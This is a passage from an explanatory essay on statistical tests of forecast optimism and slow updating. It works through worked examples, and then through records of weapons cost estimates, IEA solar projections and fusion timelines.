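| 2026 | 2045.1 | 2034.9 |
| 2027 | 2046.6 | 2033.4 |
| 2028 | 2047.6 | 2032.4 |
| 2029 | 2048.3 | 2031.7 |

The first forecaster postpones her forecast date every year for five years, and each new date is still too early. Anyone who saw only her record would call her consistently optimistic. Each of her revisions is 0.7 times the one before, so Nordhaus's b is 0.7, and the Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression gives k = 0.7/0.3 = 2.3 with c = 0. The second forecaster has the same coefficients, and the average of their two dates is 2040 every year.

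Slow updating therefore makes forecast dates too early after bad news and too late after good news, while optimism makes them too early after both. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs a forecaster who has had both kinds of news, preferably about several events. A run of postponements after one disappointment supports both explanations about equally.

A forecaster may update slowly because she hasn't noticed the news or because she doesn't want to seem to have been wrong. Kirchgässner and Müller (2006), in *Are forecasters reluctant to revise their predictions?*, argue that if forecasters are penalized for admitting a mistake, their best policy is to move only part of the way to the new estimate. They found some evidence of this in 35 years of joint forecasts by the German economic research institutes. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that such a penalty leads to the same equation as inattention,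 so we can't tell from the slope which explanation is right. They think inattention is more likely, because consumers' inflation forecasts show a similar pattern and consumers have no reputation as forecasters to protect.

If a small revision is as much trouble as a large one, forecasters will save up their changes. Baley and Turén (2024) found in *Lumpy Forecasts* that professional inflation forecasters revise rarely and by large amounts. An analyst who tests such a record year by year will see many years with no revision and a few with large ones.

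### When the forecaster changes method

Frydman and Stillwagon (2021) object that regressions of errors on revisions assume forecasters never change how they forecast. In *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH* (the rational expectations hypothesis), they ran the Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression separately for 24 forecasters of American inflation and found that the coefficients shifted over time.

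Tabor's *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* reports a slope for average forecasts of 1.12 in the 1970s, just short of statistical significance, and 0.07 from 1980 to 2019. The positive slope for the whole period, 1970 to 2021, seems to come mainly from the 1970s, so it describes most of those five decades poorly.

This objection is at least as serious for technology forecasts. Someone who starts with intuition and later builds a quantitative model has two short records, and a single constant fitted to both may not describe either one well. It is more honest to split the record where the method changed, though this leaves even fewer forecasts in each part.

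### Predicted date against date of statement

Another common test plots each predicted date against the date when the forecaster gave it, and fits a line:

predicted date = a + s × date of statement

If the engineer keeps predicting the same date, s is 0. If she always predicts that the event is the same number of years away, s is 1. Counted from the start, her predictions for her eight machines averaged 5.4 years at first, 5.9 a year later and 6.6 a year after that, so s is about 0.6.

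The usual null hypothesis is s = 0, but an unbiased forecaster's predicted date often moves later while she waits. Her slope would be 1 if the hazard were constant and 0.5 in the Cable Guy example. The slope also doesn't show whether the dates were right. A forecaster who said 2030 every year from 2020 to 2029, for a machine that arrived in 2031, would have a slope of 0 despite being too early every time.

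The usual standard error for s is also unreliable. Because a martingale wanders, a line fitted to it often has a slope that looks significant by the usual formula, even though the next step is unpredictable.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin test whether someone changes her mind more than her gain in certainty justifies. They use her probability p that the event will have happened by a fixed date. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). For a rational forecaster,

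expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

The equation holds over any stretch of the record, so it extends the rule about squared revisions from complete records to records of events that are still open.

Very large movement can count against a forecaster even in a single series. If she starts at 50%, her uncertainty is 0.25, so her movement should average 0.25 by the time the event is settled. Movement above 5 can then have at most a 5% chance, because a higher chance would push the average above 0.25. A forecaster whose movement exceeds 5 therefore fails the test at the 95% level. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.69 and then, with a more complicated proof, to about 2.07. Based on simulations, they think the true cutoff is near 1.31.

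Even the lowest of these cutoffs, 2.07, allows a lot of movement. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 70%, then swings between 70% and 30% eight times before the event happens, has a movement of 1.41. She would need 13 swings to pass the cutoff. There is no minimum for a single series, because tiny movements can be rational, as with the candidate who goes day after day without a gaffe.

An analyst with many forecast series can subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement in each one, then test whether the average difference is zero. Augenblick and Rabin suggest doing this only when total movement is at least 3. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified.

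Movement greater than the initial uncertainty would be a sign of over-reaction, but it has little to do with optimism. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a machine will arrive by 2030, then lowers it to 60%, 40%, 20% and finally zero. Her movement, the sum of her squared revisions, is 4 × 0.2², or 0.16. Her initial uncertainty was 0.8 × 0.2, also 0.16, so she passes the test. If she did the same for machine after machine, she would be far too optimistic, but only comparing her 80% forecasts with the outcomes would reveal it.

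Published dates are harder to use than probabilities, because a series of expected dates cannot show that a forecaster is irrational unless we also know how uncertain she was. If she publishes a standard deviation with her first date, we can test her whole later record, because her squared revisions, including the last jump, should add up on average to her initial variance. For a standard deviation of five years, they should average a total of 25.

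### When one kind of error costs more

A forecaster with unequal costs should publish a percentile other than her median, and a short calculation shows which one. Suppose each year too early costs the engineer an amount E, in complaints from customers, and each year too late costs her L, because a rival gets the funding. Moving her date slightly later costs L if the machine arrives before it and saves E if the machine arrives after. At her best date the two balance:

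L × P(arrival before the date) = E × P(arrival after the date)

so P(arrival before the date) = E/(E + L). Equal costs give the median. Of her seven untied machines one arrived before its date, which is what we should expect if L were six times E.

Some cost ratio can therefore explain almost any lopsided record, unless the analyst tests whether the same ratio holds throughout. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (2023) describes a 2005 framework by Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann for doing this. The framework estimates how lopsided the forecaster's costs would have to be to explain her errors, then tests whether the same costs can explain them whatever she knew at the time. If the engineer's errors imply a cost ratio of six to one on long projects and one to one on short ones, no single ratio explains her record.

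Shading can also affect the revisions. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that, under one widely used loss function, the best forecast is a weighted sum of the mean and the variance. A forecaster who shades her date early would publish her mean minus some multiple of her variance. As the event approaches, she usually becomes less uncertain and shades less, so her published dates tend to move later even if her private mean doesn't drift. She would then fail the mean-revision test even though she is behaving rationally.

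Her published dates are still optimistic in the sense used here, because they are systematically too early. But the tests can't establish that she believed them. An analyst would need her full distribution for that, or independent evidence of how bad each kind of error was for her.

### Keeping unresolved forecasts in the sample

In the examples so far, all the machines have arrived. Suppose the engineer also forecast three that haven't. She gave the first 3 years, and 9 have passed. She gave the second 5 years, and 10 have passed. She gave the third 10 years, and 6 have passed. Their slippage ratios will be at least 3.0, 2.0 and 0.6.

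Dropping the unfinished projects would make the forecaster look less optimistic than she is, since the projects that take longest are the most likely to be unfinished when someone collects the data. Treating them as if they had arrived today would also understate how long they take. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, uses the fact that each unfinished project's final ratio will be above its present value.

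The standard method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each ratio where a machine arrived, the analyst finds the fraction of forecasts still being followed that lasted beyond that ratio. Multiplying the fractions up to a given ratio gives the estimated share of all forecasts that last beyond it. The third unfinished machine drops out at 0.6, before any arrival, and the other two stay in the calculation throughout.

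| Slippage ratio | Still followed | Arrivals | Share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 1.00 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 1.20 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 1.40 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 1.50 | 6 | 2 | 40% |
| 1.75 | 4 | 1 | 30% |
| 1.80 | 3 | 1 | 20% |

Among the eight finished machines, a quarter took more than 1.5 times as long as forecast and none took more than 1.8 times. When the three unfinished machines are included, an estimated 40% take more than 1.5 times as long and 20% take more than 1.8 times. An average ratio can't be calculated from the table because nobody knows how long the slowest 20% will take. An analyst can estimate one by assuming the ratios follow a lognormal curve and fitting the curve that makes the eight known ratios and the lower limits for the three unfinished machines most probable together. This raises the geometric mean from 1.33 to about 1.57.

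For the sign test, it is enough to include every forecast whose date has passed, whether or not the machine has arrived. The two overdue machines are late whatever happens next. If all eight of the original dates have passed too, the count becomes eight late and one early, and p falls from 0.125 to 0.04. Forecasts whose dates are still in the future have to stay out even if the machine has already arrived, because early arrivals would enter the sample before late ones could and make the forecaster look more pessimistic than she is.

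Survival methods assume that knowing a forecast is unfinished gives no extra information about how late it will be. This assumption can fail if long forecasts slip by a different proportion from short ones, because an analyst has usually followed the long ones for a smaller fraction of their length. Cancelled projects are a more obvious problem. If the analyst stops following a machine when its funding ends, the method assumes that it would have arrived like the others, even though it may have lost its funding because of delays.

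## What a small number of forecasts can show

The engineer was too early on six of her seven untied machines, but the sign test gives p = 0.125, above the usual 5% threshold. No set of five forecasts can reach that threshold, because even five errors in the same direction give 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.063. Six out of six gives 0.031. The exact 95% confidence interval for her long-run share of late machines runs from 42% to 99.6%.

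The power of a test is its chance of detecting a bias that really exists. Suppose 70% of a forecaster's dates are too early in the long run. With seven forecasts, the sign test detects this only if all seven machines are late, which has a probability of 0.7⁷, or 8%. With twenty forecasts the power is about 42%. The usual approximation for 80% power is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ 0.2]² ≈ 47

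Here 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% threshold, 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and 0.2 is the difference between 70% of dates being too early and the 50% expected from an unbiased forecaster. The exact sign test requires 49 forecasts. About 20 forecasts are enough if 80% of the dates are too early, but 194 are needed if only 60% are.

Few people have published 47 technology forecasts that have since come due, so a non-significant result for one person provides very little information. A significant result exaggerates the person's optimism. If the true share of late machines is 70% and the analyst has seven forecasts, the analyst will detect the optimism only if all seven machines were late, and will then estimate the share at 100%.

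### When forecasters share their errors

The calculation also assumes that the 47 forecasts are independent, but forecasters read the same news and their forecasts often depend on the same events. If a war cuts off the supply of computer chips, every forecast for a machine that needs them will be too early.

Suppose n errors each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their average is

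(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For independent errors it would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent errors whose average would be equally precise:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If half the variance comes from the event and half from each forecaster's quirks, r is 0.5, and 50 forecasters count as 50/25.5, or about 2, independent forecasters. Adding another thousand would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this kind for sources with correlated errors and calls the upper bounds "remarkably low".

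The engineer calculated her t-statistic of 3.0 as if her eight machines were unrelated. Suppose they all needed the same new motor, and this gave her errors a correlation of 0.3. The standard error of the average is then √(1 + 7 × 0.3), or 1.76, times as large, which reduces t to 1.7. The sample variance is also too low, because errors with a shared component lie closer together than independent ones. On average, it is only 1 − 0.3, or 70%, of the true variance. Correcting for this as well reduces t to 1.4.

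| Correlation between errors | Effective sample size | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

A correlation of 0.08 is enough to push p above 0.05. Expert panels have the same problem. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, warns that ten similar experts may provide only as much information as two or three independent ones, and that the spread of their predictions may considerably understate the uncertainty. For ten experts, the formula gives two to three when the correlation is between about 0.26 and 0.44.

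An analyst can't estimate the correlation between the eight errors from those errors alone. If the motor delayed every machine by 30%, the record would look the same as if the engineer had underestimated every machine by 30%. To separate the two explanations, the analyst needs several groups of machines, with no motor shared between groups. Otherwise, the analyst has to assume a value of r and report how much the answer depends on it.

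Allowing for shared errors can reverse a published finding. Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, did not reject rationality for a panel of professional forecasters, although most earlier studies had. They attribute the difference partly to a method that allows for correlated errors across forecasters. Bakhshi and colleagues give the example of an unexpected fall in the exchange rate, which makes both the one-year and two-year inflation forecasts wrong and leads the forecaster to revise both. In their pooled data, the joint test that revisions average zero and don't predict one another gave p = 0.00 with ordinary standard errors and 0.17 after they allowed for shared errors.

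### Many revisions, one outcome

The fund managers' record contains about 160 monthly forecasts but only seven outcomes. The forecasts were too high for six of the seven years and too low for the other, so a sign test that counts each year once gives a p-value of 0.125, the same as the engineer's. Bakhshi and colleagues found a significant average error with every standard error they tried, but they stress that seven events are very few. All seven years also came soon after Britain changed how it controlled inflation, and a sensible forecaster might have needed several years to learn how well the new system worked.

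The errors in repeated forecasts of one event overlap, because each error is the sum of the revisions still to come. If revisions are uncorrelated and equally variable, a forecast with ten revisions to come shares nine of them with the next forecast, and the two errors have a correlation of √(9/10), or about 0.95. Under these assumptions, the average of n successive errors is about as informative as 3n/(2n + 1) independent ones. Ten forecasts are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and this number stays below 1.5 however many updates are added.

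An unbiased forecaster's revisions are uncorrelated but can still depend on one another, so counting each revision as a separate observation can overstate the evidence of optimism. If a technology has a 5% chance of arriving each year, for example, 36% of unbiased forecasters postpone their mean date twenty times in a row. A sign test that treats those postponements as twenty coin tosses gives p = 0.000002.

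AGI is an extreme case of this because, under any one definition, it arrives only once, however many forecasts and revisions people have made. If it comes later than nearly all of them expected, they may have shared a bias, or one unforeseeable obstacle may have delayed it. The outcome will show which forecasters were closer, but not which explanation is right. Using several definitions adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same progress or delay would affect when each one is met.

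### Pooling across events

The obvious remedy is to combine events, as *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* recommends. Joutz, Clements and Stekler (2007), in *An evaluation of the forecasts of the federal reserve*, pooled across forecasting horizons instead of testing each separately. They found systematic bias and smoothing in the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts for 1974 to 1997. Ager, Kappler and Osterloh (2009), in *The accuracy and efficiency of the Consensus Forecasts*, pooled 24 horizons for each variable they studied in 12 countries. But their data run only from 1996 to 2006, so many of the forecasts must cover the same booms and slowdowns.

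Pooling also requires an assumption about what the events have in common. Bakhshi and colleagues first assumed that the average error was the same in all seven years and found no significant link between errors and past revisions. When they let the average differ from year to year, the link became significant. They consider the second result more informative, because a forecaster who is learning may have a different average error each year. They point out that a pooled test can reject efficiency for the whole set even if some events were forecast efficiently.

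Combining forecasts from different people has a similar drawback. *Rationality and heterogeneity of survey forecasts of the yen-dollar exchange rate* tested whether forecasters in four industries were alike in their rationality, allowing for common shocks and herding, and uniformly rejected the hypothesis. An analyst who pools technology forecasts from an engineer, a chief executive and a journalist gets a larger sample, but the average may not describe any of them.

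### Testing revisions while outcomes are scarce

Analysts who don't have enough outcomes to test forecast errors can test revisions instead. *Evaluating the Efficiency of the FOMC's New Economic Projections* (Arai, 2014) tested revisions to the projections of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. The committee had published its new projections only since 2007, and Arai judged that tests on the forecast errors would have very low power. But each target year from 2009 to 2014 had between eight and thirteen revisions.

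The committee raised its projection of unemployment at the end of 2009 in all eight revisions, by an average of 0.64 percentage points (exact sign test, p = 0.008). For 2014 the average revision was −0.11 points. So the committee's early projections were too optimistic as the recession began, and slightly too pessimistic during the recovery. The average for all six years is positive and statistically significant, but mainly because of 2009 to 2011, when a single recession caused most of the revisions, so that average would be a poor guide to the committee's next forecast.

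Arai also simulated forecasters with known faults to measure the power of the tests. The test for correlation between successive revisions usually detected the faults much more often than the test for bias did. But the faulty forecasters had the same average forecast as the efficient ones, so there was no bias to find, and the result isn't a reason to prefer the correlation test for detecting optimism. Combining tests can also produce too many false alarms. In the simulations, some joint tests that should have rejected efficient forecasts 10% of the time did so up to 23.6% of the time.

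### Exact and permutation tests

Standard formulas for p-values often rely on large samples or normally distributed errors. A sign-flip test, one kind of permutation test, assumes only that each error was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. The engineer's seven non-zero log ratios allow 2⁷, or 128, combinations of signs. Only three give a total at least as high as hers: the actual one, the one with all seven machines late, and the one with machine D early instead of F. Doubling that count to include equally extreme totals in the opposite direction gives 6/128, or p = 0.047. This lies between the sign test's 0.125 and the t-test's 0.02, because the sign-flip test uses the sizes of the errors but doesn't assume a normal distribution.

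Clements and Taylor (2001) argue in *Robust Evaluation of Fixed-Event Forecast Rationality* that revisions are unlikely to be normally distributed if forecasters lose credibility by making large changes. When they tested monthly forecasts from four British institutions, the test's assumption about normality determined whether some forecasts passed as rational.

An exact test still has to account for shared errors. If the engineer's machines fall into three groups, each with its own motor, the analyst has to flip the signs of a whole group together. Arai similarly resamples all the revisions from one meeting as a unit. Three groups allow only eight combinations of signs, so the lowest possible two-sided p is 2/8, or 0.25. Reaching 0.031 would take six groups, just as it would take six independent forecasts.

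### Borrowing from other forecasters

A hierarchical model estimates each forecaster's bias from both her own record and the records of others. It assumes that true biases vary around a group average, and pulls each measured bias towards that average. This pull, called shrinkage, is strongest for the least precise records. The estimate is

estimated bias = w × own average + (1 − w) × group average

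with w = τ²/(τ² + s²), where τ is the standard deviation of true biases within the group and s is the standard error of her own average.

The engineer's average log ratio is 0.287, with a standard error of 0.0953. Suppose that records from many other engineers have an average of 0.10, meaning that a typical machine takes 11% longer than forecast, and that τ is also 0.10. Then

w = 0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 0.0953²) = 0.52

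estimated bias = 0.52 × 0.287 + 0.48 × 0.10 ≈ 0.20

This corresponds to a slippage ratio of 1.22, compared with 1.33 from her own record alone. The table also shows the case where her errors have a correlation of 0.3, and the case of a newcomer whose only machine took three times as long as forecast.

| Record | Measured ratio | Weight on own record | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, independent errors | 1.33 | 0.52 | 1.22 |
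| Engineer, correlated errors | 1.33 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| Newcomer, one machine | 3.00 | 0.12 | 1.25 |

The newcomer's huge overrun raises his estimate only a little above the engineer's, because one machine can be late for many reasons. If he really is as optimistic as that overrun suggests, the model will underestimate his bias until he has a longer record. The method also needs enough other forecasters to estimate the group average and τ. It helps little if they are all forecasting the same event, because one surprise would then shift the group average, and the model would pull everyone's estimate towards the wrong number.

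### Whether to correct the next forecast

If the engineer predicts that her next machine will take five years, an analyst could correct the forecast to 6.7 years using her measured ratio, or to 6.1 years using the shrunken ratio. Either correction could make the forecast worse, because the analyst doesn't know the engineer's true bias.

If the true bias is b and the standard error of its estimate is s, leaving the forecast alone adds b² to its expected squared error. Subtracting the whole estimated bias removes b² but adds s², so on average it helps only if b is larger than s. Subtracting half the estimate leaves b²/4 and adds s²/4, which is an improvement whenever b is larger than 0.58s. So a bias may be worth correcting even if it is too small for a significance test to detect reliably, and a partial correction is safer than a full one. These comparisons assume that the bias will be the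 same next time.

Croushore (2026), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, tested the idea on the average inflation forecast from a long-running survey of American professional forecasters. The errors averaged close to zero from 1971 to 2022 because clear biases within shorter periods had opposite signs and cancelled out. Croushore then simulated correcting the forecast every quarter from late 1980 to 2018 by adding the average error over the previous five or ten years, using only data available at the time.

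In the basic version, applying the full correction every quarter increased the typical error (the root mean squared error) by 12% with five-year windows and 21% with ten-year windows. Croushore tried two other ways of handling later revisions to the official inflation figures, and the full correction made the forecasts worse with those too. Halving the correction always gave a smaller error than applying it in full. Correcting only when a separate test found unstable bias also helped in most cases. The best combination reduced the error by 6%, but none of the improvements was statistically significant.

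Croushore's explanation is that when the economy changes, forecasters make a run of similar errors until they understand the change, and then the bias disappears. By the time an analyst has enough errors to measure the bias, it may already be fading or reversing. His results don't rule out useful corrections for technology forecasts, because an engineer who is late on almost every project may have a much steadier bias than a survey whose errors average zero over fifty years. The Treasury's uplifts for optimism bias depend on a steady bias, and applying them amounts to setting w to zero.

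A technology forecaster can learn from her record. If she has noticed that her machines take a third longer than she expects, she may already have added a third to her next estimate. If she has, an analyst who applies the historical ratio will correct the same bias twice, turning an accurate five-year forecast into one of 6.7 years.

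## Records from energy, weapons development and fusion

The RAND Corporation advised the US Air Force on which weapons to develop, and much of its advice relied on early estimates of what they would cost and when they would be ready. To find out how reliable such estimates were, RAND analysts Marshall and Meckling compared early and late estimates for 22 aircraft and missiles (*Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, 1962).

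### Estimates for American weapons

Each system's ratio is the latest available estimate of its average production cost divided by the earliest. For some systems the latest figure was an actual cost. Other programmes were unfinished or had ended early, so their ratios show how far the estimate had moved and may miss part of the final error. The ratios averaged 6.5, or 4.1 without one missile whose ratio was 57.6.

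Marshall and Meckling then adjusted for the general rise in prices, which averaged 28%, and for the military buying fewer copies than planned, since a short production run costs more per copy. The second adjustment mattered more. It also takes judgment, so two people made it separately.

| Type of system | Number | Average ratio, unadjusted | Adjusted by one analyst | Adjusted by the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
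| Cargo and tanker aircraft | 4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fighters | 9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Bombers | 3 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Missiles | 6 | 17.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| All | 22 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The adjusted average ratios of 2.4 and 3.2 are increases of 140% and 220%, not the "some 240 to 300 per cent" that Marshall and Meckling report. A few very large increases also raise these averages. The median ratio is about 1.5 in both sets of adjusted figures, so a typical system cost about 50% more than its first estimate, while five of the 22 cost at least four times their first estimates.

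They had usable dates for only ten of the systems. All ten entered service late, by 0.3 to 5 years. The average delay was 2.0 years and the average slippage ratio was 1.5. Together, these figures imply that the first forecasts were about four years long on average. Under a constant hazard, calibrated median forecasts of four years would be too early by 1.8 years on average, so the average delay alone is weak evidence of optimism. The fact that all ten systems were late is much stronger evidence (p = 0.002 on a sign test).

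That p-value treats the ten systems as independent, but the same air force ordered them all in one period of rapid technical change, so their errors may be correlated. A t-test on the logarithms of the ratios gives t = 5.1, but a correlation of 0.3 between the errors would reduce t to 2.2 and raise p to about 0.055. The real correlation is unknown, but Marshall and Meckling report that other studies, covering many more systems, found much the same delays.

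Performance came much closer to the estimates than cost or schedule did. Most of the 22 systems fell short in some respect, often reliability, but usually only slightly, and a few did better than expected. The military penalized contractors more for missing a performance requirement than for being late or expensive, so engineers who ran into trouble usually took longer or spent more. An analyst who looked only at performance would have found these forecasters nearly unbiased. In an industry with fixed launch dates, the same engineers might have delivered on time but left out features.

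Estimators also had the standard excuse that the design had changed after they priced it, so they had never estimated the cost of what the military eventually bought. Marshall and Meckling accept that design changes probably caused most of the error. They still count it as forecast error because officials choosing between weapons had used each estimate as the price of a promised level of performance.

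### Which projects got into the sample

Selection probably makes some of these errors look too small. The ten systems with dates all reached service, so the average excludes any missile that the military abandoned after years of delay. When several early dates were available, Marshall and Meckling generally used the ones that made the error smallest. For three of the most ambitious systems, the earliest surviving cost estimate came late in development, when the engineers already knew a good deal. Estimates for cargo aircraft may look accurate partly because the Air Force could buy a commercial aircraft if its own design became too expensive, which would have removed the worst overruns from the record.

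Choosing the lowest cost estimate can make approved estimates too low even when contractors are unbiased. Suppose two contractors propose designs that would cost the same, each makes an unbiased estimate with an independent, normally distributed error, and the military picks the lower estimate. That estimate will be too low by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Marshall and Meckling wonder why so much of the error was bias and so little was scatter. They point to contractors' eagerness to win approval, but picking the lowest estimate would produce some bias even if the contractors were honest.

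Technical experts sorted the 22 systems by how big an advance each required. The adjusted cost ratios averaged 1.3 or 1.4 for small advances, about 1.8 for medium ones and between 3.4 and 5.0 for large ones. The experts may have known which programmes had gone badly, which could have influenced their sorting. Still, the same pattern appears across the types of aircraft. Cargo planes used engines that had already flown for years, while missiles needed new computers, guidance and propulsion all at once.

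### Slow updating in energy forecasts

Nordhaus tested weak efficiency on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of his 51 tests. The tests can't be fully independent, since a jump in the oil price affects all three kinds of forecast, but a result this lopsided is hard to attribute to chance.

The correlations between revisions are evidence of slow updating, but they don't show whether the forecasts were optimistic. Reversing the sign of every revision in the data would turn an optimist's record into a pessimist's and leave every correlation unchanged.

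*Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, by Nordhaus and Steven Durlauf, covers about 1,200 revisions by four major forecasters and their consensus between 1978 and 1982. Nordhaus and Durlauf concluded that forecasters absorb news slowly, which would fit a dislike of large, sudden changes.

A forecaster whose errors lean in one direction could still be rational if it considers misses in that direction less harmful than misses in the other. Auffhammer (2005), in *The Rationality Of EIA Forecasts Under Symmetric and Asymmetric Loss*, tested the annual forecasts of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) and found strong evidence that its errors in several series, including oil, coal and gas prices, are consistent with such a preference.

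The agency's errors also differ in direction from fuel to fuel. According to the EIA's *AEO Retrospective 2025* (2026), American gas production rose faster than most of its projections, in some years even faster than in a special case with abundant supply, while coal production fell faster than projected. A forecaster who is slow to recognize change would underestimate the growing fuel and overestimate the shrinking one.

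### Solar power, forecast too low for thirty years

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. In a column for pv magazine, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland describe their 2025 study comparing the outlooks from 1993 to 2022 with what happened. The IEA was largely right about total energy demand, but its projections of growth in renewable electricity were too pessimistic throughout, most of all for solar power.

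The energy researcher Koomey noticed in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the IEA made the same mistake every year. It raised the starting point of its projection to match the latest installations but hardly changed the trend after that. Suppose annual installations grow by 30% a year from 100 units, and a forecaster always expects them to stay at the latest level. Her forecasts for year five will be 100, 130, 169, 220 and 286, and the outcome will be 371. Her revisions are all upward and get bigger each year. A forecaster who is slow to absorb a single piece of news makes smaller and smaller revisions as she catches up. This one never catches up, because she updates her data every year but still assumes that installations will stop growing.

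The IEA also publishes a shorter-range forecast in its annual *Renewables* report. *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022) compares three of these forecasts for the same five years, which makes them true fixed-event forecasts. Capacity is in gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Year of report | Forecast additions of renewable capacity, 2022–26 | Revision |
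|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,092 GW | – |
| 2021 | 1,496 GW | +404 GW |
| 2022 | 1,920 GW | +424 GW |

The five years aren't quite over, but even the highest forecast was too low. pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) cites an IEA figure of 800 GW for all renewable additions in 2025, up 16% from 2024. The two years therefore added about 1,490 GW, well above the 2020 forecast for all five years. The 2022 forecast would be right only if the other three years added a total of 430 GW, but SolarPower Europe, a trade association, has figures in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026) that imply solar alone added about 450 GW in 2023.

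The IEA eventually revised downwards in October 2025, cutting its forecast of renewable growth between 2025 and 2030 by 5%, or 248 GW. Solar accounted for over 70% of the reduction, according to the IEA's *Renewable electricity* (2025). The IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* (2025) attributes the cut mainly to policy. The United States was ending tax incentives early, which almost halved the forecast for that country, and China had replaced fixed prices with auctions. Forecasts for India, Europe and most developing countries went up. The October report also forecast nearly 600 GW of solar additions in 2025, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). The outcome was 605 GW, though most of the year had already passed when the report came out.

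One cut after years of increases doesn't tell us whether the bias has gone. The next report won't settle it either, because its forecast covers a different period and so isn't a revision of the earlier one. WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026) gives the latest figure as almost 4,800 GW for 2026 to 2031, compared with 4,600 GW a year earlier for a period ending in 2030.

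### Were the outlooks forecasts at all?

Defenders of the IEA reply that the *World Energy Outlook* contains scenarios rather than forecasts. Koomey explains that its "New Policies Scenario" assumed governments would keep their current policies and renew them when they expired. If governments then adopted stronger policies, the assumption no longer held, and the gap between the scenario and the outcome can't be scored as a forecasting error. Many governments did strengthen their support for solar power, which could explain why the gaps were all in one direction.

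The defence is strongest for the revisions of 2022 and 2025. The IEA's *Energy security concerns and new policies lead to largest ever upward revision* links the 2022 revision to the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Gabbatiss lists new policies in Europe, the United States, China and India that plausibly justify that revision. But the 37% increase between the 2020 and 2021 reports came before the invasion. The *Renewables* reports are also plainly forecasts, since the IEA calls them that and says what it expects to happen.

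The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2024* (2024) describes its "Stated Policies Scenario" as based on market data and technology costs as well as policy. If solar panels became cheaper than the IEA had assumed, more would have been built even under unchanged policies. The direct test would be to rerun the old models with the policies governments later adopted and see how much of the gap between forecast and outcome remains.

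A rougher test uses the IEA's goal-based scenarios, which show how the world could meet a climate target. These assume much stronger policies than governments have adopted, so if policy explained the gap, they should contain too much solar power. Pielke (2025), in *Hits and Misses*, plotted the LUT data and found that actual solar installations had far exceeded even these scenarios, while nuclear power had fallen short of every one of them since 2010.

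The most ambitious scenario in the 2022 outlook had solar installations peaking at 657 GW a year in 2040. The world installed 605 GW in 2025 by the IEA's count and 664 GW by SolarPower Europe's. pv magazine USA's *Annual added PV capacity will more than quadruple to 650 GW* (2022) gives 2030 as the year installations reach 650 GW. If that figure comes from the same scenario, the scenario had installations rising quickly until 2030 and then hardly changing for a decade. Its forecast was then about five years too late, rather than the fifteen suggested by comparing 2025 with the 2040 peak.

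The test isn't conclusive, because a goal-based scenario is only one route to a target. Its designers can include fewer solar panels if they assume more nuclear power and lower energy use. Pielke notes that these scenarios had energy demand levelling off from about 2020, which hasn't happened. So the scenarios don't strictly imply that the IEA thought faster solar growth was impossible, but they make it hard to believe that weak policy assumptions were the main reason for thirty years of low solar projections.

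Those thirty years of outlooks are also much weaker evidence than they appear, because the outlooks all missed the same boom. By SolarPower Europe's count, China installed 57% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025, and the whole record may reflect little more than one large surprise about Chinese factories. The LUT researchers are not neutral, since in their own models solar power supplies most of the world's energy by 2050. They expect the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030. SolarPower Europe expects it to fall to 612 GW in 2026 and then grow to 864 GW in 2030. If that forecast is right, the IEA's critics will have been too optimistic.

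### Fusion, and the joke about thirty years

A fusion power plant would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, but none has yet supplied a grid. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the joke that fusion is "always 30 years away" against statements they collected from 45 publications between 1986 and 2022. They conclude that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking", because scientists' expected wait rose from 19.3 years to about 28 and has since fallen to 17.8.

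| Year | Expected wait for a demonstration plant | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

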